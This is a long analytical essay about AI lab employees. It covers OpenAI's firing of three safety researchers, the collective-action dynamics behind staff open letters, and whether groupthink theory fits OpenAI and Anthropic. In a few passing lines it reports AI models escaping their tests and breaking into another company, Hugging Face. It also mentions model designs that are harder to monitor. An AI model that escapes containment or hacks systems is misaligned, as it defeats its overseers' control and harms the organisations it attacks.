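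Constantin wrote that investigators reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the break-in, so contact with him wasn't suspicious in itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. It also mentioned the separate arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, which suggests that the company had reasons to worry about security unrelated to its critics.

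Many people use disappearing messages as an ordinary privacy setting. Once the messages are gone, they can't help OpenAI prove a leak or help the researchers disprove one.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and made it public. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say they don't know who the source was, and that the article harmed their efforts to persuade companies to agree on limits to such designs.

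Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and the letter says he tried to follow the company's policies while the company was still writing them. In a post quoted by Forlini, he said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. NPR quoted him as saying he got no details and nothing in writing.

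Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to Korbak and colleagues, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni believed they supported it. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He wrote on X that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

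Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT hadn't done so. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with hers. When she clicked on a sensitive one by mistake, the letter says, she told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

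OpenAI gave reporters an internal memo by an unnamed research leader. The memo praised the three fired researchers for their contributions to safety and agreed with their recommendations to embed outside auditors in the company, preserve monitorability and support open dialogue with outside safety researchers. The leader denied any retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes an October 9 post on X in which the company said that it had acted after a thorough investigation and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company called the researchers' actions a breach of trust and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

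Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked with outsiders about their work, or that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether the researchers had permission, whether any confidential information left the company, and whether the reasons OpenAI gave were its real ones. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and said the three had put safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. OpenAI hasn't said which policies they broke or what information they mishandled, so an outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quoted a lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who withheld judgment for the same reason, though he doubted that any law protected disclosures to private safety groups.

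### How a dismissal affects the people who stay

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues' main complaint is that the people they used to work with are now afraid to speak and work as they did before. They argue that if conduct that was normal a month ago can end a career, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang told those former colleagues more bluntly that they could be next.

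A dismissal can have this effect even if the company was right to make it. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI punishes people for working closely with outside safety groups. She then sees the company dismiss three people who did this. If she thinks such dismissals are five times as likely at a company that punishes this work as at one that doesn't, her odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and her estimate from 10% to about 36%. That update is reasonable given what she knows, even if OpenAI doesn't punish this work.

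If OpenAI had named a particular file that one of the three sent to a particular person, she could check whether she had ever done anything similar, and her estimate might stay near 10%. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons to say little about individual staff, but OpenAI's vagueness left employees to guess at the details, and the rumors that Wang and the others complained of suggest that they did.

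The effect would probably be strongest on people whose jobs resemble Korbak's. A researcher who works with evaluators has to decide every week what to tell them, while someone who trains models and never talks to METR can avoid the danger without giving anything up. Evaluators who get only the most cautious answers will learn less about the models, even if no one withholds a serious concern.

The evidence that colleagues are afraid comes mainly from the three researchers, who want the public to see their dismissals as harmful. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff from before and after October 1. Several weeks after that date, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic talked to Mills about unreleased models. So fear hadn't silenced everyone, although people who will speak to a reporter anonymously may still keep quiet in a meeting.

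### Evidence of openness

The letter also contains some of the best evidence that OpenAI staff could speak freely before October. Korbak and colleagues write that they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts, and that this openness was part of what made it special. The description helps them, since it supports their claim that their conduct was normal. But people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter the company, and the three could have made a more damaging case by saying that staff had always been afraid, if that were true.

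Their account also fits what other employees did. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July call to pace the frontier. OpenAI staff have also publicly backed a colleague's right to voice views they reject. A nervous newcomer can see from this that she can disagree with her team and keep its respect, but her colleagues can't promise her how the executives who decide whether she keeps her job will react.

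In October 2025, after OpenAI had sent subpoenas to nonprofit groups that criticized it, Joshua Achiam, then head of its mission alignment team, wrote on X that this didn't seem great. He opened the post by saying that it was "possibly a risk to my whole career", though he still had a senior job at the company four months later.

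## Open letters and how private worry becomes public

If employees share a concern but are all afraid to raise it, none of them will find out that the others agree. An open letter can correct this by showing staff how many colleagues will put their names to the concern. It can also give a false impression of agreement, because people sometimes sign things they don't fully believe.

### Misjudging what colleagues think

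In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of attitudes to drinking at Princeton University. Students rated their own comfort with drinking habits on campus and estimated the average student's. They typically believed the average student was more comfortable than they were. That can't be true of students as a whole, so many were misjudging one another. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately doubt a view but each thinks the others hold it.

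Over one semester, the men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed was the norm, though the women's didn't. Students who thought their views differed from the norm also felt more alienated from the university. If labs work the same way, a worried engineer might persuade herself not to worry, or leave a company where most people privately agreed with her.

It's an easy mistake to make at work, because people judge their colleagues by how they act. An engineer sees the others meet deadlines and joke about the next launch. She doesn't see them lie awake worrying, and they don't see her worry either.

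In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He thought it explained why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. Many people had hidden their opposition, so nobody knew how much of it there was. Once the protests had grown, some people who had been content under the old governments began to hide that. Likewise, if staff at an AI lab who had hidden their worry about risk began to voice it, colleagues who weren't worried could start to hide that.

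Nobody appears to have published a measurement of pluralistic ignorance at a frontier AI company. A lab could easily measure it with an anonymous survey asking staff for their own estimate of the risk and their guess at their colleagues' average estimate.

### A petition with 100 possible signatories

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how small differences between people can decide whether a crowd acts. He gave each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before she will. His main example was a riot, but the model suits a petition with a public list of names just as well:

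signatures in the next round = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the current number of signatures

Suppose each of a company's 100 employees will sign an open letter once a certain number of colleagues have signed, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs first, the person with threshold 1 signs after seeing that name, and so on until all 100 have signed.

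If the employee with threshold 1 becomes slightly more cautious and needs to see two names instead, the first person still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, and the petition ends with one signature. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no opinion poll would detect. Yet a reporter would describe the first company's workforce as in revolt and the second's as content except for one employee.

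An organizer can rescue the second petition in at least two ways. She can persuade one of the most reluctant employees to sign unconditionally, which gives the list two names and restarts the chain. She can also collect names privately and promise to publish them only if enough people agree. If she asks who would sign alongside 50 others, 51 people say yes. When she publishes their names together, each of them has enough co-signers, and the remaining 49 employees then sign one by one.

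| What happens at the company | Thresholds | Final signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone signs in public, one at a time | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| One person becomes slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| The most reluctant person also becomes a volunteer | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3 … 98 | 100 |
| The cautious company, with 51 names collected privately | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |

An employee's threshold, the number of signatures they want to see before adding their own, is separate from their opinion about AI. A researcher whose visa depends on her job may be terrified of the technology and still want 80 names ahead of hers, while a rich co-founder with mild worries may sign first. Some people with high thresholds don't agree with the petition at all and sign only to avoid being among the last holdouts. Who has signed also matters, since one name from a manager or a close friend can carry more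 weight than fifty from people in another building.

### November 2023: 747 of 770

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later testified that the reasons concerned "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By Monday, more than 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023) reported that 747 employees, or 97% of the staff, had signed by the end of that day.

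The employees who signed had sincere reasons. The board had removed a successful leader with little explanation, and the staff wrote that its members lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Someone worried about AI risk could also have thought a careful OpenAI was better than one whose researchers had left for Microsoft, as the signatories threatened to do. The threat was noncommittal, because they wrote only that they "may choose to" leave.

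The employees also had money at stake. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman returned. Platformer also cited equity worth millions of dollars as a reason most staff preferred the company Altman had been building.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, didn't sign the letter and has said there was pressure to do so. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should go but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent replacement. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony from Natasha McCauley, one of the directors, that the board had heard Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". If so, some staff were hearing this from the two men likely to be running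 the company again within days.

The signatures also put pressure on people who hadn't signed yet. An employee who stays when 100 colleagues threaten to leave still has a company to work for, but when 700 do, she faces an empty office and worthless shares, whatever she thinks of Altman. Her threshold for signing may therefore reflect a reasonable forecast about her job more than fear of disapproval.

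Ilya Sutskever's case shows that signing an open letter can reveal little about what the signer believes. He wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", voted to remove him, and then signed the letter calling for Altman's return. In testimony quoted in The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to lose than OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he described signing as "a Hail Mary" to stop the company's destruction and did not say that he had come to trust Altman.

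Mowshowitz argued that a figure like 95% approval becomes meaningless if staff expected the company to punish people who didn't sign. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 97% of all staff signed, including 99% of those who really wanted Altman back. If half of those who didn't want him back also signed, 96% of the staff supported him. If 90% of the doubters signed, his support falls to 78%, and if 95% of them did, it falls to 50%. The letter rules out a workforce that was mostly willing to defy him, but it is compatible with many private doubters.

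### Thirteen names in June 2024

Seven months later, on June 4, 2024, current and former lab employees published "A Right to Warn" with only 13 signatories. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while employed at a frontier lab.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies "that may be failing to address these issues". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish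 staff who made confidential information about risk public after other channels had failed.

Under the threshold model, the letter's 13 signatures could mean that almost nobody agreed, or that more people would have signed if a few others had gone first. The letter came out weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, when employees had good reason to fear for their equity. A current employee considering signing would have seen no colleague's name on the list.

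But some people sincerely disagreed with the letter. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, called the fourth request "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgment. He wrote that lab leaders had always tolerated employees who talked about p(doom) in public, as long as they kept confidential information private, and he feared the letter would damage that trust. Mowshowitz doubted that there was only one red line, and noticed that OpenAI's staff didn't talk in public as though there were.

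Platformer complained that the 13 signatories offered few details of what OpenAI had done wrong, though the agreements they were protesting may have kept them from saying more. Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should protect people who did have warnings to give, and to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI. A signature could therefore reflect a specific grievance or a general principle.

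### Google and OpenAI staff on the Pentagon's demands

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Although the dispute wasn't about catastrophic risk, the signatories described their aim in terms close to Prentice and Miller's.

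Google and OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that its rival would accept the demands. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). In another passage, which Reece (2026) copied to his blog, they gave their aim as "shared understanding and solidarity". If each company would refuse as long as the other did, the companies needed reliable information about each other more than persuasion. The letter could supply only part of that information, since employees can show what they want but can't commit their executives.

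Axios counted more than 160 signatories from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the first Thursday evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, about half of them named, and by March 10 there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). This growth is consistent with early signatures making later ones easier, although more people also learned of the letter through press coverage. The organizers verified where signatories worked and let them stay anonymous. This makes signing less risky, but the next person is probably less encouraged by an anonymous signature, because she can't tell whether it belongs to anyone she knows.

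The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to demand the same limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Writing to a sympathetic leader is safer than challenging a hostile one, and may be more useful if the leader can repeat the argument to other executives.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of these letters to deal with catastrophic risk, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It said that AI could greatly improve the future but that this was "not guaranteed". According to the letter, the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and there was "a real risk" that AI would then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. The letter said society might need more time, but competition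 kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

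The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 1,224 the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) summarized the summer's open letters in *Open letters about AI development*. Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, had signed too. Because the organizers gathered more than a thousand names before they published, nobody had to be the first public signatory. This resembles the fourth row of the table, except that in the model, publishing enough names brings in everyone else, and this list grew by only 17% in five days. A shortage of names probably wasn't what stopped most of the people who hadn't signed. They may have disagreed, not cared, or never seen the letter, and some may have been waiting for someone on their own team to sign.

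Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories were anonymous, by akrolsmir's count, compared with almost half in 2024. Achiam, who had criticized "A Right to Warn", signed this letter under his own name. So did Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the earlier letter.

Worry surely spread somewhat between the 2024 letter, which 13 people signed, and the 2026 letter, which more than a thousand signed, since models had improved enormously and one had just broken into another company. But staff in 2024 were criticizing their employers and asking for protection when they disclosed secrets, while staff in 2026 were asking the government for something their employers also wanted. Many people with the same private opinion in both years would therefore have signed only the second letter.

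### How many of the staff signed

Andrew Trask, who leads the technology nonprofit OpenMined, worked out what share of each company's employees had signed the letter by the evening of July 28. His figures appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
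| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee, and about five times as likely as a Google employee. That fits the three companies' reputations, but the figures are rough because LinkedIn counts everyone who lists the company as an employer, including people in sales, recruiting and finance. Two companies whose technical staff are equally likely to sign can therefore have different overall rates. If 20% of technical staff signed at both companies and nobody else did, the overall rate would be 10% if technical staff were half the workforce and 3.3% if they were a sixth. In practice, some non-technical staff did sign, including a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic.

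The Google figure has a more basic problem, because its total of 10,219 can cover only a small part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which employs nearly 200,000 people. Yet the signatures come from across Google, including at least one from its cloud division. Trask also counted by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count someone twice if the company's name appears twice in her entry.

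A better estimate would divide the number of research staff who signed by the number who received the letter, but nobody outside the companies knows how many received it. Mowshowitz noticed that far more than 4% of the most prominent people had signed, and thought the organizers had focused on them.

Nanda wrote that he was glad to see "consensus across labs". The signatories came from every large lab except xAI, but about 96% of the staff in Trask's table hadn't signed. Leo Gao, who had argued that most lab employees have no strong opinion about such things, could sign the letter himself and still be right about the others. A long list of famous names may even lead staff who aren't worried to wrongly assume that nearly everyone else is.

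### When the chief executive signs too

Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Meta's chief AI scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, so its employees were agreeing with a position their company had held for nearly two months.

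When a company's leader signs an open letter, employees risk less by signing it too. A worried engineer who sees her chief executive's name knows that hers won't offend him. An ambitious colleague with no particular worry can sign just as safely, perhaps hoping to be noticed. As a result, more worried people sign, but the average signature is weaker evidence that the signer is worried.

In each of two hypothetical companies, half the staff are worried. At the first, whose chief executive has signed an open letter, 16% of worried employees and 4% of the others also sign, for an overall rate of 10%. At the second, whose leaders disapprove of the letter, 3.5% of worried employees and 0.5% of the others sign, for an overall rate of 2%. Judging by signatures, worry appears five times as common at the first company, though it is equally common at both. A signature is four times as likely to come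 from a worried employee as from an unworried one at the first company, and seven times as likely at the second.

Meta was closer to the second company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that, on the day Meta's chief AI scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg said rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Even so, akrolsmir counted 62 Meta employees on the list. Their signatures are probably better evidence of private worry than most of Anthropic's 533, although the chief scientist's signature made it somewhat safer for them to sign.

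It isn't clear how much of the letter the companies wrote. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the day after it came out that OpenAI had helped shape its language. In another Axios account of his remarks, *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he credited OpenAI's researchers. Individual researchers may have edited a draft and so influenced their employer's position, or the company's policy staff may have edited it, in which case employees were signing something their management had already approved. Both could have happened, since the same people may have spoken to the organizers and to their bosses.

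The signatories' comments reveal more than their names, because each person had to write their own and the comments differ. About 70 signatories left comments on the first day. Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Vie McCoy, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

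John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Worry becomes common knowledge when each person is worried, knows that the others are too, and knows that the others know this. A public list of signatories can create that shared knowledge in a way that separate private conversations can't.

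### Softer words and more signatures

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was progress but "still softpedaling". He found the opening claim that a better future is "not guaranteed" too weak, given that experts disagree over whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilization. He wrote that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it immediately. He also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI has the potential to wipe people out.

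His best point was about the phrase "emerging risks". A member of the public would think of models that break out of a test and hack a company, but he suspected that many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Both groups could approve of the phrase without realizing how differently they understood it. He would have preferred to write that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

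Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and liked Soares's sentence better than the original. But he thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had said "stop", and that the organizers had made the best trade-off they could between saying more and getting more signatures. He considered the ambiguity deliberate and correct, because people who expect a disaster and people who merely want to be prepared could support the same next step, and "pace" didn't have the associations of "pause" or "shutdown". He read the reference to existing government work as a pitch to the White House, whereas Soares thought it was pretending that everything was under control.

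Altman and other lab leaders had already signed a 2023 statement that named extinction as a risk, so explicit language doesn't always drive executives away. But they asked for very little in that statement. A letter that named extinction and also proposed a way to slow the companies down would have been harder to sign.

Mowshowitz is probably right about how to build a coalition, but the method makes the letter a poor measure of belief. If 80 people in a company think the risk is above 1%, and 15 of them think it is above 25%, a petition worded for the larger group can gather 80 names without showing that anyone holds the stronger view. An employee who puts the risk at 40% will learn that many colleagues are concerned, but not whether any are as concerned as she is. The organizers could have asked signatories to mark which of several statements they accepted, though journalists would then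 have reported the smaller numbers.

### Self-interest and hype

Other critics thought the letter served the companies' interests. They had some reason for suspicion, since the heads of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta each published an AI policy proposal in the same two weeks. The Next Web described a common complaint that big labs use safety letters to burden smaller competitors with rules, but noted that nobody had proved this motive. The AI Daily Brief listed regulatory capture, virtue signaling and naivety about China among the charges, and found some merit in all of them.

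A warning that AI may soon escape human control also advertises how powerful the product is. Axios reported that while Altman was in Washington talking about pacing, his main topic with officials was the abilities of OpenAI's unreleased Astra model. He may have been both frightened by Astra and proud of it, and officials would have found it hard to tell a warning from a sales pitch.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." This objection has some force against Amodei, who could at least slow his own company, but very little against an engineer at Google, who can stop only her own work. The signatories answered that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to a rival. People who reject that argument will find the letter unconvincing regardless of who signed it.

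One reader replied to Mowshowitz that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as in November 2023, but doubted that this one could change US policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful because they give officials cover to act. Both claims could be true even if the signatories were not especially worried.

An employee risks little by signing a letter that her company endorses, so people who doubt her sincerity will look for a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon was among the hundreds of Anthropic signatories listed on the first day. Six weeks later he resigned, giving up his unvested stock.

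## Whether "groupthink" describes these companies

When colleagues agree on something that outsiders find strange, critics often call it groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word more narrowly, for what happens when a small, close-knit group facing an urgent decision puts agreement ahead of weighing its options. He listed the conditions that lead to it and the symptoms it produces, which can be compared with conditions and behavior at OpenAI and Anthropic to see how well they fit.

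### Janis's theory

*Groupthink* begins with President Kennedy's question after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, "How could we have been so stupid?" Kennedy's advisers were among the most talented people in American government, so Janis looked for the cause in how they worked together. He studied three other failures: leaving Pearl Harbor unprepared in 1941, and escalating the wars in Korea in 1950 and Vietnam in the 1960s. He compared these failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Nearly the same people handled the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, which suggested that their methods mattered more than their abilities.

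*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the research that followed and traced how the theory developed. In his 1972 book, Janis named four conditions that make groupthink likely: the group is close-knit, it has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, and it has no methodical way of comparing options. After studying the Watergate cover-up for the 1982 edition, he added a shared ideology, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure, though he didn't find low self-esteem in the Watergate group.

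Janis illustrated eight symptoms of groupthink from his cases. Members feel invulnerable. For example, when Admiral Kimmel learned that his staff had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, he joked that they might be just off Honolulu, and they were on their way there. Members also explain away warnings. In 1964 some officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks, and when someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that four more weeks would. Members take their own morality for granted, and they hold stereotypes of their opponents, such as the belief that Fidel Castro's air force was too weak to matter.

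Members also pressure doubters. President Johnson greeted Bill Moyers, an aide with misgivings about Vietnam, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Doubters censor themselves, as the historian Arthur Schlesinger did when he opposed the Bay of Pigs plan in a memo but said little in meetings. Because everyone takes silence for consent, the group seems unanimous. Finally, some members act as "mindguards" who protect the leader from unwelcome information. Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that President Kennedy had made up his mind.

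Groups affected by groupthink consider few options, often only two. They don't reconsider the options they rejected, or the one they prefer when they learn of new risks. They make little use of experts, notice mainly the facts that support their preference, and have no plan for setbacks.

Janis thought that members of such groups mostly stop doubting, and don't just hide their doubts for fear of punishment.

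### How the theory has fared

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the theory on public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases. Esser reports that leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than leaders in the other cases, as Janis would have expected, but weren't more negative about their opponents.

In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues used books and articles about ten historical decisions to compare each group's process with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. They agreed with Janis about all seven cases he had analyzed in detail. But the people who wrote those books and articles knew how the decisions had turned out, and may have remembered the failures as more foolish than they looked at the time.

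The same study found that the pursuit of agreement was strongly linked to poor structure and procedures but only weakly to closeness and stress. Clark McCauley had also reanalyzed Janis's cases in 1989 and found that the groups were close-knit in both the successes and the failures. Insulation, similar members and a leader who promoted his own plan were better predictors. McCauley also concluded that some advisers in two of the failures, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, had gone along without being persuaded. So groupthink can change what people say without changing what they believe, a possibility Janis had played down.

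Experiments support the role of closeness even less. In a 1985 study by Carrie Leana, members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. A 1994 analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between closeness and the quality of decisions. The results for leadership are more consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution usually discussed fewer facts or fewer options, and in Leana's study they tended to adopt the leader's solution even though they privately agreed with it less.

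Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink. Few of the experiments had produced bad decisions, which are supposed to be groupthink's main result. Nobody had shown that groupthink requires all seven of the theory's conditions, or that it gets worse as more of them are present. Esser describes a jury that had five of the conditions but none of the symptoms, probably because it worked methodically and no leader pushed a verdict.

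The harshest criticism comes from *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), which compares the idea to a mythical monster that people blame for every dead goat. It cites a 2000 experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 23, so the two successes are weak support for the theory, and the seven reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) noted that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, so much of the theory is unproven rather than refuted.

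The evidence supports a more modest version of the groupthink theory, in which a leader who announces a preference narrows the discussion and a group without a methodical procedure tends to overlook things. The evidence on a group's insulation and the similarity of its members comes mostly from historical cases. Some researchers emphasized time pressure after studying the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but neither McCauley nor Tetlock and colleagues found that it predicted groupthink.

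### OpenAI and Anthropic, condition by condition

In the table below, "met" means that public evidence fits the condition. Nobody has measured these conditions inside either company.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | Not met: its leaders split in 2020 and again in 2023 | Met at first: seven people who had left OpenAI founded it |
| Little contact with outsiders | Met: staff can't discuss their work in detail with friends | Met: few outsiders can examine its strongest, unreleased models |
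| Leader pushes an option | Met: Altman told staff to rush out a chatbot in 2022 | Unknown: Amodei shares his views with staff, but outsiders don't see how he runs decisions |
| No methodical procedure | Not met on paper: it has a published safety framework | Not met on paper: it has had a framework since 2023 |
| Similar members | Not met: recruits brought habits from Google and Amazon | Met at first: most early staff came from the AI safety community |
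| Stress from an outside threat | Met: executives reportedly said tests had to move fast so models could ship | Met: Coxon described pressure to race |
| Low self-esteem | Unknown: the Hugging Face break-in was a failure, but its effect on leaders isn't public | Unknown: its models also escaped from tests, with the same uncertainty |

Anthropic fits these conditions somewhat better than OpenAI, mainly because of how it began. Nolan reports that many of its early employees were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Former employees told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. The workforce is therefore probably less uniform than it was, though the founders' shared background may still matter in the meetings where they make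 decisions.

The symptoms fit less well:

| Symptom | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling invulnerable | Not met: its chief scientist called for "extreme caution" | Not met: its stock prospectus warned of "existential risks" |
| Explaining away warnings | Met, by lawmakers' account: executives set aside a warning about monitoring | Unknown: its reasons for dropping its pledge to pause may be sound |
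| Belief in its own morality | Met: Musk told the founders that they had right on their side | Met: its president says its "safety-first" culture sets it apart |
| Stereotypes of rivals | Unknown: staff insult rivals on X, but leaders may see them more clearly | Met: Coxon described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China |
| Pressure on doubters | Unknown: it dismissed three safety researchers for disputed reasons | Not met: Hubinger kept his job after backing Coxon |
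| Self-censorship | Met in 2024: all four current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" hid their names | Unknown: executives sound calmer in the press, but may speak freely at work |
| Seeming unanimity | Not met: staff argue publicly about company policy | Not met: staff disagree about whether to train new models |
| Mindguards | Unknown: outsiders can't see what news reaches Altman | Unknown: outsiders can't see what news reaches Amodei |

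Janis wrote in 1989, as quoted by Aldag, that a diagnosis of groupthink requires "practically all the symptoms". Even counting every symptom whose presence is unknown, OpenAI would have six of the eight and Anthropic five, so neither company meets that standard. A looser standard would include almost any organization that makes a mistake.

The symptom of groupthink that fits both companies best is belief in their own morality. It probably matters most in the argument that a less careful rival would build the technology instead. Coxon told Axios that "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", so there is clearly time pressure too. But the research gives little reason to think time pressure produces groupthink.

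Open disagreement is the strongest evidence against describing these companies as cases of groupthink. Curi describes largely permissive policies that let researchers share their opinions on X, and an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company has "a lot of debate". Researchers helped change OpenAI's position on regulation and complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A group affected by groupthink would also be unlikely to consider as many as three options, but Mills found staff at both companies arguing over whether to release their newest models, keep them for internal use or stop training new ones.

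But Janis was writing about small groups. When a critic objected that Nixon's 12 advisers hadn't been close during Watergate, Janis replied that only five people belonged to the group that mattered. A researcher's dissenting post shows that a company of thousands isn't unanimous, but it's much weaker evidence about the few executives who approve a training run. Some of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers also had doubts in the cases Janis attributed to groupthink.

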